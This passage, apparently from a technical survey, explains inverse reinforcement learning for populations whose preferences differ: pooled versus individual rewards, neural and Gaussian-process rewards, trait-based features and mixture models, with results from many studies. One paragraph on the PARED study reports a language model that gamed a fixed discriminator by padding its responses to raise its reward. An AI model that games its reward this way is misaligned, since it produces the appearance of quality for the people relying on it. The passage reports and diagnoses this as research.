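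In that study, as in the route example, the pooled weights were unlike anyone's. One of the features for lane changes was urgency, which rises as the merging lane runs out. Its weight was 0.126 for the cautious driver and 0.151 for the aggressive driver, but only 0.008 in the pooled reward. Each set of weights adds up to about one, so the pooled reward made urgency almost irrelevant although both drivers cared about it. Some of this could be noise, since there were only about 20 trips from each driver, but it is still a reason not to read pooled weights as a description of a typical driver.

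Disagreement also matters outside driving. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked 23 students to inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump either earned 10 points or burst the balloon, losing all the points earned from it. Liu and colleagues fitted one linear maximum-entropy reward to all the students, then separate rewards to those who pumped most and those who pumped least. The bold group's reward put more weight on the number of pumps so far, while the cautious group's put more on how earlier balloons had ended.

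On test data, the average log-likelihood was −1.36 for the pooled reward, −0.89 for the bold group's reward and −1.40 for the cautious group's. These figures come from different sets of people, so they don't show that the pooled reward predicted the cautious students' behaviour better than their own group's reward did. The average numbers of pumps imply 12 bold and 11 cautious students. Weighting the groups by size gives an average of −1.13 for the separate rewards, so splitting the students seems to have improved predictions overall. Liu and colleagues did not fit a separate reward for each student because 30 balloons per student were too few.

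Even with plenty of data, differences between demonstrators' fitted rewards may not reflect stable preferences. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues fitted linear rewards to individual taxi drivers in Shenzhen, China, as they looked for passengers. New drivers' weights on features such as the number of pickups in an area kept changing as they learned to earn more, while their weights on personal features, such as distance from home, stayed much the same. If a new driver and an experienced one weight pickups differently, the difference may reflect skill more than preference.

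The same driver can also appear to have different preferences in different places. In *cGAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear maximum-entropy reward to a single Shenzhen driver's searches for passengers, once for the east of the city and once for the west. The driver seemed to prefer faster traffic and less popular areas in the east, and the reverse in the west. About 90% of drivers had significantly different weights in different places. The features may have been too crude to capture a consistent aim, such as finding a passenger quickly. Giving each driver their own linear reward would not solve that problem.

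Zhang and colleagues also tested how well models predicted drivers' choices in places left out of the training data. Across 3,044 high-earning drivers, linear rewards fitted separately to each driver had an average error of 0.69, measured as the distance between predicted and observed choice probabilities. Separate neural models did only slightly better, but a neural model trained on many drivers together, with each driver's home location, working hours and familiarity with the area as inputs, cut the error to 0.50. The researchers did not test a pooled linear reward, so we can't tell whether it would have done better than the separate linear fits. The results do suggest that learning about each person separately wastes useful information from everyone else.

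### When a pooled reward is good enough

A pooled reward can work well when people differ only a little. Suppose the drivers in the route example have weights of (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead of (5, 0) and (0, 5). The pooled weights are about 3.1 on each feature, fairly close to the drivers' average of 2.5. The pooled reward predicts that 42% of trips will use the compromise route, compared with a true figure of 37%. Each driver values their own behaviour at 2.58 and the pooled imitation at 2.39, a loss of 7%, compared with 49% in the original example.

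For small disagreements, the average loss is approximately

$$\operatorname{tr}(V\Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of people's weights, $V$ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across routes for someone with the average weights, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Halving everyone's distance from the average weights divides this loss by four. Disagreement about a feature that hardly varies between the available routes costs almost nothing, since nobody can act on it.

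Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more general reason to think that small errors in a model of behaviour may do little harm. They studied a single demonstrator whose choices differ slightly from what the model assumes. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred weights is at most a constant times the gap between the real and assumed choice probabilities. The main condition is that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the weights. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a weight rises, it must not become more likely again as the weight rises further.

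Treating mild disagreement as an error in a model of the average person might give a similar result, but a sharply divided population can break the condition, because the average of two curves with concave logarithms need not have a concave logarithm. Hong and colleagues also proved that, without the condition, a tiny change in behaviour can cause a large error in the reward when actions are continuous. They consider this unlikely in practice because the change has to target exactly the actions in the data.

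People have little reason to differ on some tasks. *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) modelled the eye movements of ten people searching for objects in images. For each person, a model trained on the other nine predicted that person's eye movements on new images about as well as a model trained on that person alone. The rewards were not linear, but the comparison still shows that pooling demonstrations loses little accuracy when people pursue the same goal in much the same way. In a preliminary test, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that weights fitted to one person's arm movements also predicted a second person's well.

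Even when people differ, a pooled model may perform better because it has more data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a system that learned when to prompt people to look after their teeth. Its reward model predicted the effect of a prompt and did not infer preferences from demonstrations, but the trade-off is similar. The researchers expected participants to respond differently from one another, but each had only 140 decision points. In simulations, one model for everyone achieved an average outcome of 69.7, compared with 69.4 for separate models, and did no worse for the quarter of participants with the poorest outcomes.

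The intended use also matters. If a road authority only wants to know the total miles that drivers cover on motorways, and the roads stay the same, the pooled model matches the observed total by design, whether everyone uses motorways a little or a few people use them all the time. The model can still get the traffic on each road wrong, as with the puddle, and even a model that fits exactly can predict badly once a new road is added.

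Shared rewards can be useful on a large scale. Worldwide, the regional rewards in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* predicted 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed score based on travel time and penalties. They achieved this large improvement without modeling individual preferences, though they were more flexible than a linear reward on a few features. The study did not compare them with rewards for individual users, so it does not show how many of the remaining errors come from differences between drivers.

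## What a more flexible single reward repairs

In the puddle example, the pooled linear reward sends too many walkers through the middle, partly because position is its only feature. The positions are −1, 0 and 1, so any weight that makes one side better than the middle makes the other side worse than the middle by the same amount.

Adding the square of position as a second feature solves this. The square is 1 on both sides and 0 in the middle, so a positive weight on it gives both sides a higher reward than the middle. The best fit has a weight of 0 on position and about 2.31 on its square, which makes each side about 10 times as likely as the middle. The model predicts that 47.6% of walkers go left, 4.7% go through the middle and 47.6% go right, exactly matching the recorded shares. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, so the same algorithm can fit it.

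### Learning the shape of the reward

Hand-made features help only if the designer thinks of the right ones. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun describe a driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. A weighted sum of speed and distance to the police can't express this preference, because it gives extra speed the same value everywhere. A feature that equals 1 only when the car is both that fast and that close would capture it, but the designer would have to already know the rule.

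Levine and colleagues instead learn the shape of the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions. It assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, the similarity between states $i$ and $j$ is

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_m \lambda_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2\Big),$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ in state $i$, $\beta$ sets how widely rewards vary, and $\lambda_m$ sets how much feature $m$ matters. The algorithm chooses some reference states and searches for their rewards and for the values of $\beta$ and $\lambda_m$. It looks for values that make the demonstrations likely under the maximum-entropy model while keeping the reward function simple. The rewards of all other states follow from their similarity to the reference states.

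In a test on a grid of coloured objects, a cell's reward was positive near two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations, the reward learned by the Gaussian process produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. Linear maximum-entropy rewards improved with more data but still did worse. On the simulated highway with discrete features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the roads it had learned from, but much better on new ones. The earlier methods found rewards that worked on the training roads without identifying the features that mattered. Levine and colleagues expect linear methods to do about as well as the Gaussian process when good features are already known.

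The main drawback is cost, since the computing time grows with the cube of the number of reference states. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network instead. Let $\mu_D(s)$ be the average number of visits to state $s$ in the recorded trips, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ the number that the model expects. The average log-probability of a recorded trip has the same form as with a linear reward:

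$$\ell = \sum_s \mu_D(s)\, r(s) - \log Z.$$

A small increase in the reward of state $s$ raises the first term in proportion to the recorded visits and $\log Z$ in proportion to the expected visits. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

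With a linear reward, $\partial r(s)/\partial w_i$ is the feature $f_i(s)$, so the gradient is the difference between observed and expected feature totals. With a neural network, backpropagation computes how each parameter affects each state's reward. *Watch This* (2016) explains that this links the errors in visit frequencies to the parameters most relevant to them. The backward and forward passes over the road network stay the same.

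The puddle example shows why the extra capacity helps. If all rewards start at zero, the model predicts that a third of the walkers go each way, which is 14.3 percentage points too few on each side and 28.6 too many in the middle. With a reward linear in position, the gradient multiplies these errors by −1, 0 and 1, so they cancel and the weight stays at zero. In a small network with one unit active only on the left and another active only on the right, each unit's weight gets a gradient of 0.143, so the rewards of both sides rise until the predicted shares match the recorded ones.

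Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their method on a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The network recovered this rule better than the Gaussian process or the linear reward. An earlier method that builds features by combining yes-or-no conditions would have needed 512 combinations, one for each possible pattern of nine cells. But a designer who knew the rule could have given a linear reward two features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue".

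The network's flexibility had drawbacks. On the coloured-object grid, it needed more demonstrations to do as well as the Gaussian process, and it was slightly more prone to overfitting when the researchers added irrelevant features. Training a network can also get stuck at a local maximum.

The demonstrations in these experiments all pursued a single reward, with 30% random actions mixed in. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that they focus on one demonstrator. The results are good evidence that networks can learn complicated rewards, but the experiments don't test what happens when people disagree.

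### Rewards from discriminators

Adversarial methods learn from a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell recorded behaviour from the model's own. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the policy so that the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrators'. If people take trajectory $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$ and the policy takes it with probability $q(\tau)$, the ideal discriminator's score is

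$$\phi(\tau) = \log \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The score is positive for trajectories that people take more often than the policy does. Once the policy matches people's behavior, the score is zero everywhere and no longer works as a reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by building the policy's probabilities into the discriminator, so that the part it learns is a reward.

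Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) point out in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* that many methods use a policy that can express only one kind of behaviour. If such a policy is trained to maximise the likelihood of the data, it averages the different behaviours, so in the puddle example it would wade through the middle. If it is trained adversarially, it tends to settle on one behaviour, such as always passing on the left.

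Their own method adds up a series of discriminators:

$$R(\tau) = \log q_0(\tau) + \sum_t \phi_t(\tau),$$

where $q_0$ is an initial guess and each $\phi_t$ estimates how far the current total still is from the recorded behaviour. In the puddle example, suppose the initial guess sends a third of the walkers each way. A perfect first discriminator would score each side at 0.36 and the middle at −1.95. The gap is 2.31, the same as the weight on the square of position. Real discriminators make mistakes, so later ones correct what earlier ones missed, and each adds capacity.

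Freymuth and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker that takes five steps and can go up or down at each one. They learned a reward using a policy that combined 10 different behaviours, then used that reward to train a new policy that combined 25. The new policy found good paths that the first policy had not covered. With an adversarial method adapted for the same task, the new policy mostly repeated paths the first had found.

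They argue that such a reward remains useful if some of the paths become blocked. That makes sense for a robot that can do a task in several equally good ways, but it can fail when people take different paths because their preferences differ. Suppose a fence blocks the left side of the puddle. The fitted reward predicts that 91% of walkers will pass on the right and 9% will wade, but half will actually wade, because walkers who prefer the left like the right even less than the middle. The pooled data can't show whether each walker likes both sides or only one.

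### Why matching frequencies isn't enough

The same problem appears if we follow one walker for two days. Someone who passed on the right yesterday has a 99.8% chance of preferring the right, so their true chance of passing on the right today is 95%. The single reward predicts 48%, the same as for everyone else. It also predicts that 45% of walkers will pass on the same side both days, when the true figure is 90%.

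This limitation applies to Markov decision processes in general. As Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove, any mixture of policies has the same occupancy measure as some single policy that depends only on the current state. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

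$$x_{sa} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a share $\lambda_j$ of the population follows policy $\pi_j$, which has occupancy measure $x^j$. The matching single policy is

$$\hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j x^j_{sa}}{\sum_{a'} \sum_j \lambda_j x^j_{sa'}}.$$

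In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the population does overall.

The proof relies on conservation of flow. Visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

$$\sum_a x_{sa} = \alpha_s + \gamma \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\, P(s|s',a),$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations. Because they are linear, the population's average, $\hat x = \sum_j \lambda_j x^j$, satisfies them too. Syed and colleagues also show that any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of the policy that chooses each action in proportion to $x_{sa}$. For $\hat x$, that policy is $\hat\pi$.

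Suppose a trip crosses a river and then a mountain range, and each crossing has a toll road and a free road. Both river roads lead to the same town before the mountains. Half the drivers always pay and half never do. The single policy takes the toll road half the time at each crossing, so it predicts the right traffic on all four roads and the right average of one toll per trip. But it predicts that half of all trips will include exactly one toll, though no driver makes such a trip.

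If the single policy gives every available action a nonzero probability, some reward produces that policy. Rawat and Rust's method constructs one by taking the logarithm of each action's probability. A flexible enough single reward can therefore reproduce how often the population takes each action in each state, but it doesn't preserve the consistency of each person's choices.

A larger network alone can't solve this. The deep maximum-entropy gradient depends on the recorded trips only through the visit counts $\mu_D$, which are the same whether each driver is consistent or switches at random. A reward that scores whole trips, like that of Freymuth and colleagues, can rule out paying exactly one toll, but it still treats a driver's separate trips as unrelated. To predict that the same person will make similar choices again, the model needs information about who is acting.

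### Adding what is known about the person

A cheap way to provide that information is to add features that combine the situation with known traits of the person. Let $z_j$ be the person's traits, such as age or type of vehicle. The reward becomes

$$R(s,a,z) = \sum_i \Big(w_i + \sum_j u_{ij} z_j\Big) f_i(s,a).$$

A person's weight on feature $i$ now depends on their traits, but the reward is still linear in the unknown numbers $w_i$ and $u_{ij}$, so the standard maximum-entropy algorithm can fit it by treating each product $z_j f_i$ as another feature. The data must include the person's traits for each trip.

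Suppose the walkers who prefer the left all live to the left of the path, and those who prefer the right all live to the right. Let $z$ be −1 for the first group and 1 for the second. A reward with a single weight of 3 on the product of $z$ and position reproduces every walker's choice probabilities. It also correctly predicts that half of the walkers will wade if a fence blocks the left side. A reward based only on the square of position also needs just one weight, but it doesn't include which side each walker lives on.

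Traits rarely predict preferences so well. If home location matches preference for only 80% of walkers, a reward with both the product and the square predicts that 76% of people who live on the right will pass on the right. That is correct for the group as a whole, but for a member who passed on the right yesterday, the true chance is 95%, and the reward still predicts 76%. Past choices can also serve as traits if the data show which trips belong to the same person. Models with a hidden code infer the relevant trait from behaviour.

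A reward that uses traits also has fewer parameters than separate rewards for each person. With the 22 features from the Pittsburgh taxi study and five traits, it would have 132 weights, compared with 550 if each of the 25 drivers had a separate reward. The trait-based reward could also make predictions for a new driver whose traits are known. Zhang and colleagues' neural model of Shenzhen taxi drivers, which beat separate rewards for each driver, used traits in a similar way.

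As with individual rewards, the weights on traits may reflect skill or knowledge as well as preference.

### What Google Maps' parameters describe

A very large model can still contain almost no information about individuals. Rawat and Rust describe Google Maps' route model as, to their knowledge, the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google trained the 360-million-parameter model on 110 million trips. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the model improved the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters.

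These are relative gains over Google's earlier hand-tuned scores. For two-wheelers, the share of exact matches rose from about 45% to 56% in nine test areas. Google had no worldwide two-wheeler data for the comparison.

Almost all of the reward model's parameters are adjustments to the rewards of individual road segments. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports about 360 million of these adjustments, compared with 144,000 parameters in a neural network and about 3,900 in a linear reward for the whole world. In the test areas, the adjustments without the network predicted 49.3% of car trips exactly, 3 percentage points more than the network without the adjustments.

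Better route suggestions did not always mean a better model of how people's choices vary. With the segment adjustments alone, the average log-probability of the routes people drove was −26.7, far worse than the linear reward's −3.9. Combining the adjustments with the network raised the average to −2.9 and gave the most exact matches. The training algorithm mattered less. With the combined reward, Google's new algorithm beat maximum entropy by only 0.2 percentage points on exact matches for cars.

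Many of the largest adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because of a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for it. In Spokane, the data marked a stretch blocked by flexible posts as drivable, and the model learned a large negative reward for it. These corrections help everyone who drives there, whatever their preferences.

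The network's inputs are also features of roads, including travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Google calculates and stores each segment's reward in advance, then searches for the best route when someone asks for directions. Two people who request the same car trip therefore get routes based on the same rewards. The study mentions personalisation only as a possible next step, although The Decoder, a technology news site, said the algorithm would make suggestions "more personalized".

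The model takes some account of who is travelling. Google trained separate rewards for different regions of the world, and for cars and two-wheelers. Rewards from one region predicted routes less well in others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of local preferences. Differences in roads or map data quality could also contribute.

A shared reward gives everyone the same suggestion, so the more people disagree about a trip, the less a better shared reward can help. In the puddle example, no single suggestion can match more than 47.6% of the walkers, but suggestions based on where each walker lives would match 95%.

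### A small reward for different audiences

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to Google, using very few parameters and a separate reward for each audience. Its method, PARED, trains a language model to answer the same question differently for adults and children. PARED scores each response on helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five measures of topic. A discriminator then learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses, using a weighted sum of these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. Each audience has its own 44 weights and a constant. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration.

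The researchers used 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to copy the demonstrations, then trained it further with the two rewards. An AI judge compared its responses with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won, excluding ties.

| Training | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 71.9% | 85.8% |
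| Copying, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% |

PARED improved the responses for both audiences, while maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made them worse. The demonstrations therefore seem to contain useful information about how to balance the features, and a few dozen weights were enough to capture some of it.

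The small number of features also made a failure easier to diagnose. When the researchers kept the discriminator fixed during training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words). The discriminator's weights on length, 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, showed that it scored longer responses higher. The model had learned to raise its reward by writing more, and its overall win rate was only 58.1%. Regularly updating the discriminator on new responses kept the average near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed discriminator.

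The evidence is weaker with other models. When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3-4B, PARED raised the overall win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but the gain came almost entirely from responses for children. Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness did better there, at 75.9%.

GPT-5.1 wrote the paper's demonstrations for each audience, so the experiments don't test whether the method can capture real differences between people. The main comparisons also don't include a pooled reward for both audiences or a neural reward with more capacity. The results suggest that small rewards can work when the audience is known, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from giving each audience its own reward.

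## Mixtures of several linear rewards

A flexible single reward can match how often a population takes each action, but it can't distinguish a walker who always passes on the right from one who switches sides at random. Another remedy is to use several simple rewards. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) argues for this on practical grounds. A single reward that explains every observation may be complicated, and finding it means searching a very large space of functions. If an algorithm splits the observations into groups, a much simpler reward can explain each group.

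A mixture model assumes that the population consists of $K$ types. Type $k$ has its own reward weights $w_k$ and produces a share $\rho_k$ of the trajectories. The data don't show which type produced which trajectory, so the standard method starts with a guess and alternates between two calculations. One uses the current rewards to estimate which type probably produced each trajectory, and the other uses those estimates to fit a reward to each type's trajectories in the usual way.

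### Guessing types and refitting rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. They used expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method for data with missing labels. The goal is to find the weights and shares that make the $N$ recorded trajectories most probable:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k P(\tau_i|w_k).$$

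The sum inside the logarithm ties the types together, so we can't maximise this for one type at a time. Expectation-maximisation gets round the problem by introducing $z_{ik}$, a guess at the probability that trajectory $i$ came from type $k$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for any guesses that add up to one for each trajectory,

$$\ell \ge \sum_{i,k} z_{ik} \log \frac{\rho_k P(\tau_i|w_k)}{z_{ik}}.$$

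The two sides are equal when the guesses follow Bayes' rule:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k P(\tau_i|w_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j P(\tau_i|w_j)}.$$

The guessing step computes these probabilities from the current rewards and shares. The refitting step then holds them fixed and maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. That side is a sum of separate terms, so each type gets its own update:

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ik}, \qquad w_k = \arg\max_w \sum_i z_{ik} \log P(\tau_i|w).$$

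The second update is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the type. With a maximum-entropy model, type $k$'s weights must reproduce the weighted feature averages

$$\tilde f_k = \frac{\sum_i z_{ik} f(\tau_i)}{\sum_i z_{ik}}.$$

Each guessing step makes the two sides of the inequality equal, and each refitting step raises the right-hand side or leaves it unchanged. The likelihood therefore never falls from one round to the next.

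Suppose each walk along the path now passes three puddles, and the algorithm starts with two types of equal size, with weights of −1 and +1 on position. A pass on the right is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely for the right-hand type as for the left-hand type. The reverse is true of a pass on the left, and wading through the middle is equally likely for both. A walk that goes right, right, middle is therefore 55 times as likely for the right-hand type, so it belongs to that type with probability 98%. A walk that goes right, left, right is only 7.4 times as likely for the right-hand type, which gives a probability of 88%. The refitting step counts this second walk as 0.88 of a walk for the right-hand type and 0.12 for the left-hand type.

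If half the walkers have a true weight of −3 and half have a true weight of +3, and there are very many walks, the first round moves the estimates from ±1 to ±2.86 and the second moves them to ±3.00. The fitted mixture then reproduces the true share of each path, the walkers' consistency from day to day and their response to a fence. If each walk had only one puddle, other mixtures would fit the data equally well.

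If the data record who took each trip, the same calculation can group people instead of trips. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all of a person's trips, as if they were one long trajectory, so a few individually ambiguous trips can together identify the person's type.

### The first experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated demonstrator always avoided the puddles, and another ignored them. The data were five trajectories from the first demonstrator and seven from the second. The reward depended on whether a cell was the goal, a puddle or ordinary ground.

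The researchers allowed five types. After 10 rounds, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies of them, and the researchers matched these to the demonstrators by hand. The algorithm assigned the clear-cut trajectories correctly and divided the probability for ambiguous ones between types. For instance, it gave one path from the demonstrator who ignored puddles a 30% chance of coming from the one who avoided them, which is reasonable because someone who ignores puddles may still miss them by chance.

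The second test used a driving simulator with three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. One person acted out four styles: a safe driver, a student who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and two drivers who hit every car, one who stayed on the road and one who didn't mind leaving it. The reward depended on speed, collisions and time off the road. The algorithm grouped the recordings into up to six types, then used a new recording of the student style to infer that driver's type and choose how to drive.

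Measured by the student's own reward, this worked better than learning from the new recording alone or pooling all the recordings as if they came from one driver. The researchers tried seven learning methods in the refitting step, and the two that maximise likelihood did best. These were maximum entropy and their own method, which makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of half its long-term value.

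These tests show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence about real populations. The first used 12 trajectories from two artificial demonstrators. In the second, one person imitated four driving styles chosen to be very different, and the researchers scored the driving on only one of them. The styles included trying to hit every car, which few real drivers do, and people who differ less would be harder to separate.

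### Bad starting points

The likelihood never falls, but it can stop rising before it reaches its highest point. In the puddle example, suppose both types start with the same weight. Every walk then has an equal chance of belonging to either type, so both refits use the same averages and return the pooled weight of 0. Further rounds change nothing, so the two types stay identical even though the walkers disagree. Random starting weights avoid this exact tie, but the algorithm can still get stuck with one type covering two groups of people while two other types divide a third group.

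*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposed a better starting point. Before any reward learning, it adds up each trajectory's features and runs a standard clustering algorithm on the totals. The size of each cluster gives a type's starting share. The type's starting reward weights are either a maximum-entropy fit to the cluster or the cluster's average feature totals. The second option makes sense if the features are first shifted so that their overall average is zero, because a cluster with more motorway driving than average then starts with a positive weight on motorways.

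They tested this on randomly generated grids that a demonstrator crosses from bottom to top. Each grid has lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass, and each type of demonstrator prefers one of them. The table gives averages over 100 grids with 100 demonstrations each. The grouping error is zero for a perfect grouping, and the value lost compares the learned rewards with the true ones after matching them up as well as possible. Lower figures are better in every column.

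| Starting point | Rounds needed | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True types known | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting the algorithm from clusters with fitted rewards did about as well as knowing every demonstrator's true type. Random starts produced much worse groupings, though their likelihood was almost as high. This suggests that likelihood can be a poor guide to which run found the right types, even though a common precaution is to run the algorithm many times and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

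Snoswell and colleagues also proved when their starting point should be good. The main condition is that types are well separated in feature space. For a typical trajectory $\tau$ of some type, any typical trajectory $a$ of the same type and any trajectory $b$ from outside it, they require

$$f(\tau) \cdot \big(f(a) - f(b)\big) \ge d$$

for some positive margin $d$. The typical trajectories of each type must also lie close together compared with this margin. If the conditions hold, the first round of expectation-maximisation barely changes the guesses about who belongs to which type. The bound on that change shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, apart from a term that reflects the clustering algorithm's mistakes. This guarantees that the starting point is close to a place where the algorithm would stop. It doesn't guarantee that the rewards are correct.

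In the walker example, a walk's score is the number of puddles passed on the right minus the number passed on the left. On a walk past three puddles, someone with a weight of +3 scores 2 or 3 about 99% of the time, and someone with a weight of −3 scores −2 or −3 just as often. Clustering would separate these groups almost perfectly. But with weights of ±1, 10% of walks score 0 and another 4% have the wrong sign.

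Real data may not be well separated. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three types to taxi trips in Porto, using 24 features based on road type, number of lanes and area of the city. Starting from clusters with fitted rewards cut the average training time from 198 minutes to 68, but the mixture predicted new trips no better. Starting from average features took longer than starting at random, which the researchers attribute to the data substantially violating the separation condition.

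In the fitted mixtures, 85% to 90% of drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits. The rest differed in which roads and areas they preferred. Since passengers sometimes ask for the cheapest or fastest route, some of the fitted rewards may describe passengers' wishes instead of drivers' tastes. The published comparison covers only different starting points, so it doesn't show how much better three rewards predict than one.

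### How many types?

Expectation-maximisation needs the number of types in advance. The likelihood of the training data can't determine this number, because an extra type can always duplicate an existing one, so adding types never lowers the maximum likelihood. In the puddle grid, three of the five types were duplicates, which did no harm. With noisier data, an extra type is more likely to fit random variation in the sample.

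Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing different numbers of types on trajectories left out of the fitting, or using a rule such as the Bayesian information criterion. This criterion favours the model with the lowest value of

$$p \log N - 2\ell,$$

where $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. With the 22 features from the Pittsburgh taxi study, each extra type adds 22 weights and one share. With about 1,850 training trips, a new type would have to raise the total log-likelihood by about 87 to be worth adding, or somewhat less once we allow for redundant weights.

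Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, instead let the number of types vary during the fitting. They used a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing the data into groups. Before looking at what happens in a trajectory, the model gives it the following chances of joining an existing type or starting a new one:

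$$P(\text{type } k) = \frac{n_k}{N-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of other trajectories already in type $k$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new types appear. If nine trajectories form two types, one with six and one with three, and $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger type, 30% of joining the smaller one and 10% of starting its own.

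For each trajectory in turn, the algorithm draws a proposed type from these probabilities. If the type is new, the algorithm also draws a random reward for it. It accepts the proposal if the trajectory is at least as likely under the proposed reward as under the current one. If the trajectory is only a third as likely, the algorithm accepts with a probability of one third. It then moves each type's reward a small, partly random step towards a better fit.

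After many rounds, this produces a collection of plausible groupings and rewards instead of a single answer. The random moves also let the algorithm escape some local optima where expectation-maximisation would get stuck.

Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway with three artificial drivers. One preferred to drive fast in the left lane, one preferred to do so in the right lane, and one drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table shows averages over 10 datasets, with the value lost measured under each driver's true reward.

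| Method | Types found | Value lost on training trajectories | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Expectation-maximisation did worst when it was given the correct number of types. It found only 2.2 on average, so it must often have merged drivers who wanted different things, and those mistakes hurt performance far more than fitting every trajectory separately did. Allowing six types helped a lot, perhaps because more random starting rewards made it more likely that each driver would get one. Grouping trajectories improves on learning separate rewards only if the right trajectories are grouped together.

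The same pattern appeared in the video game *Mario Bros*, where four players each completed three runs. One was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one avoided both and headed for the end. The Dirichlet-process method found five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's runs with those of the player who was good at both, and split the enemy killer's runs between two types. Expectation-maximisation with up to four types merged runs by different players, even after 100 restarts.

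The learned rewards were easy to interpret. The coin collector type, for example, had a weight of 1.00 on collecting a coin and −0.81 on killing an enemy.

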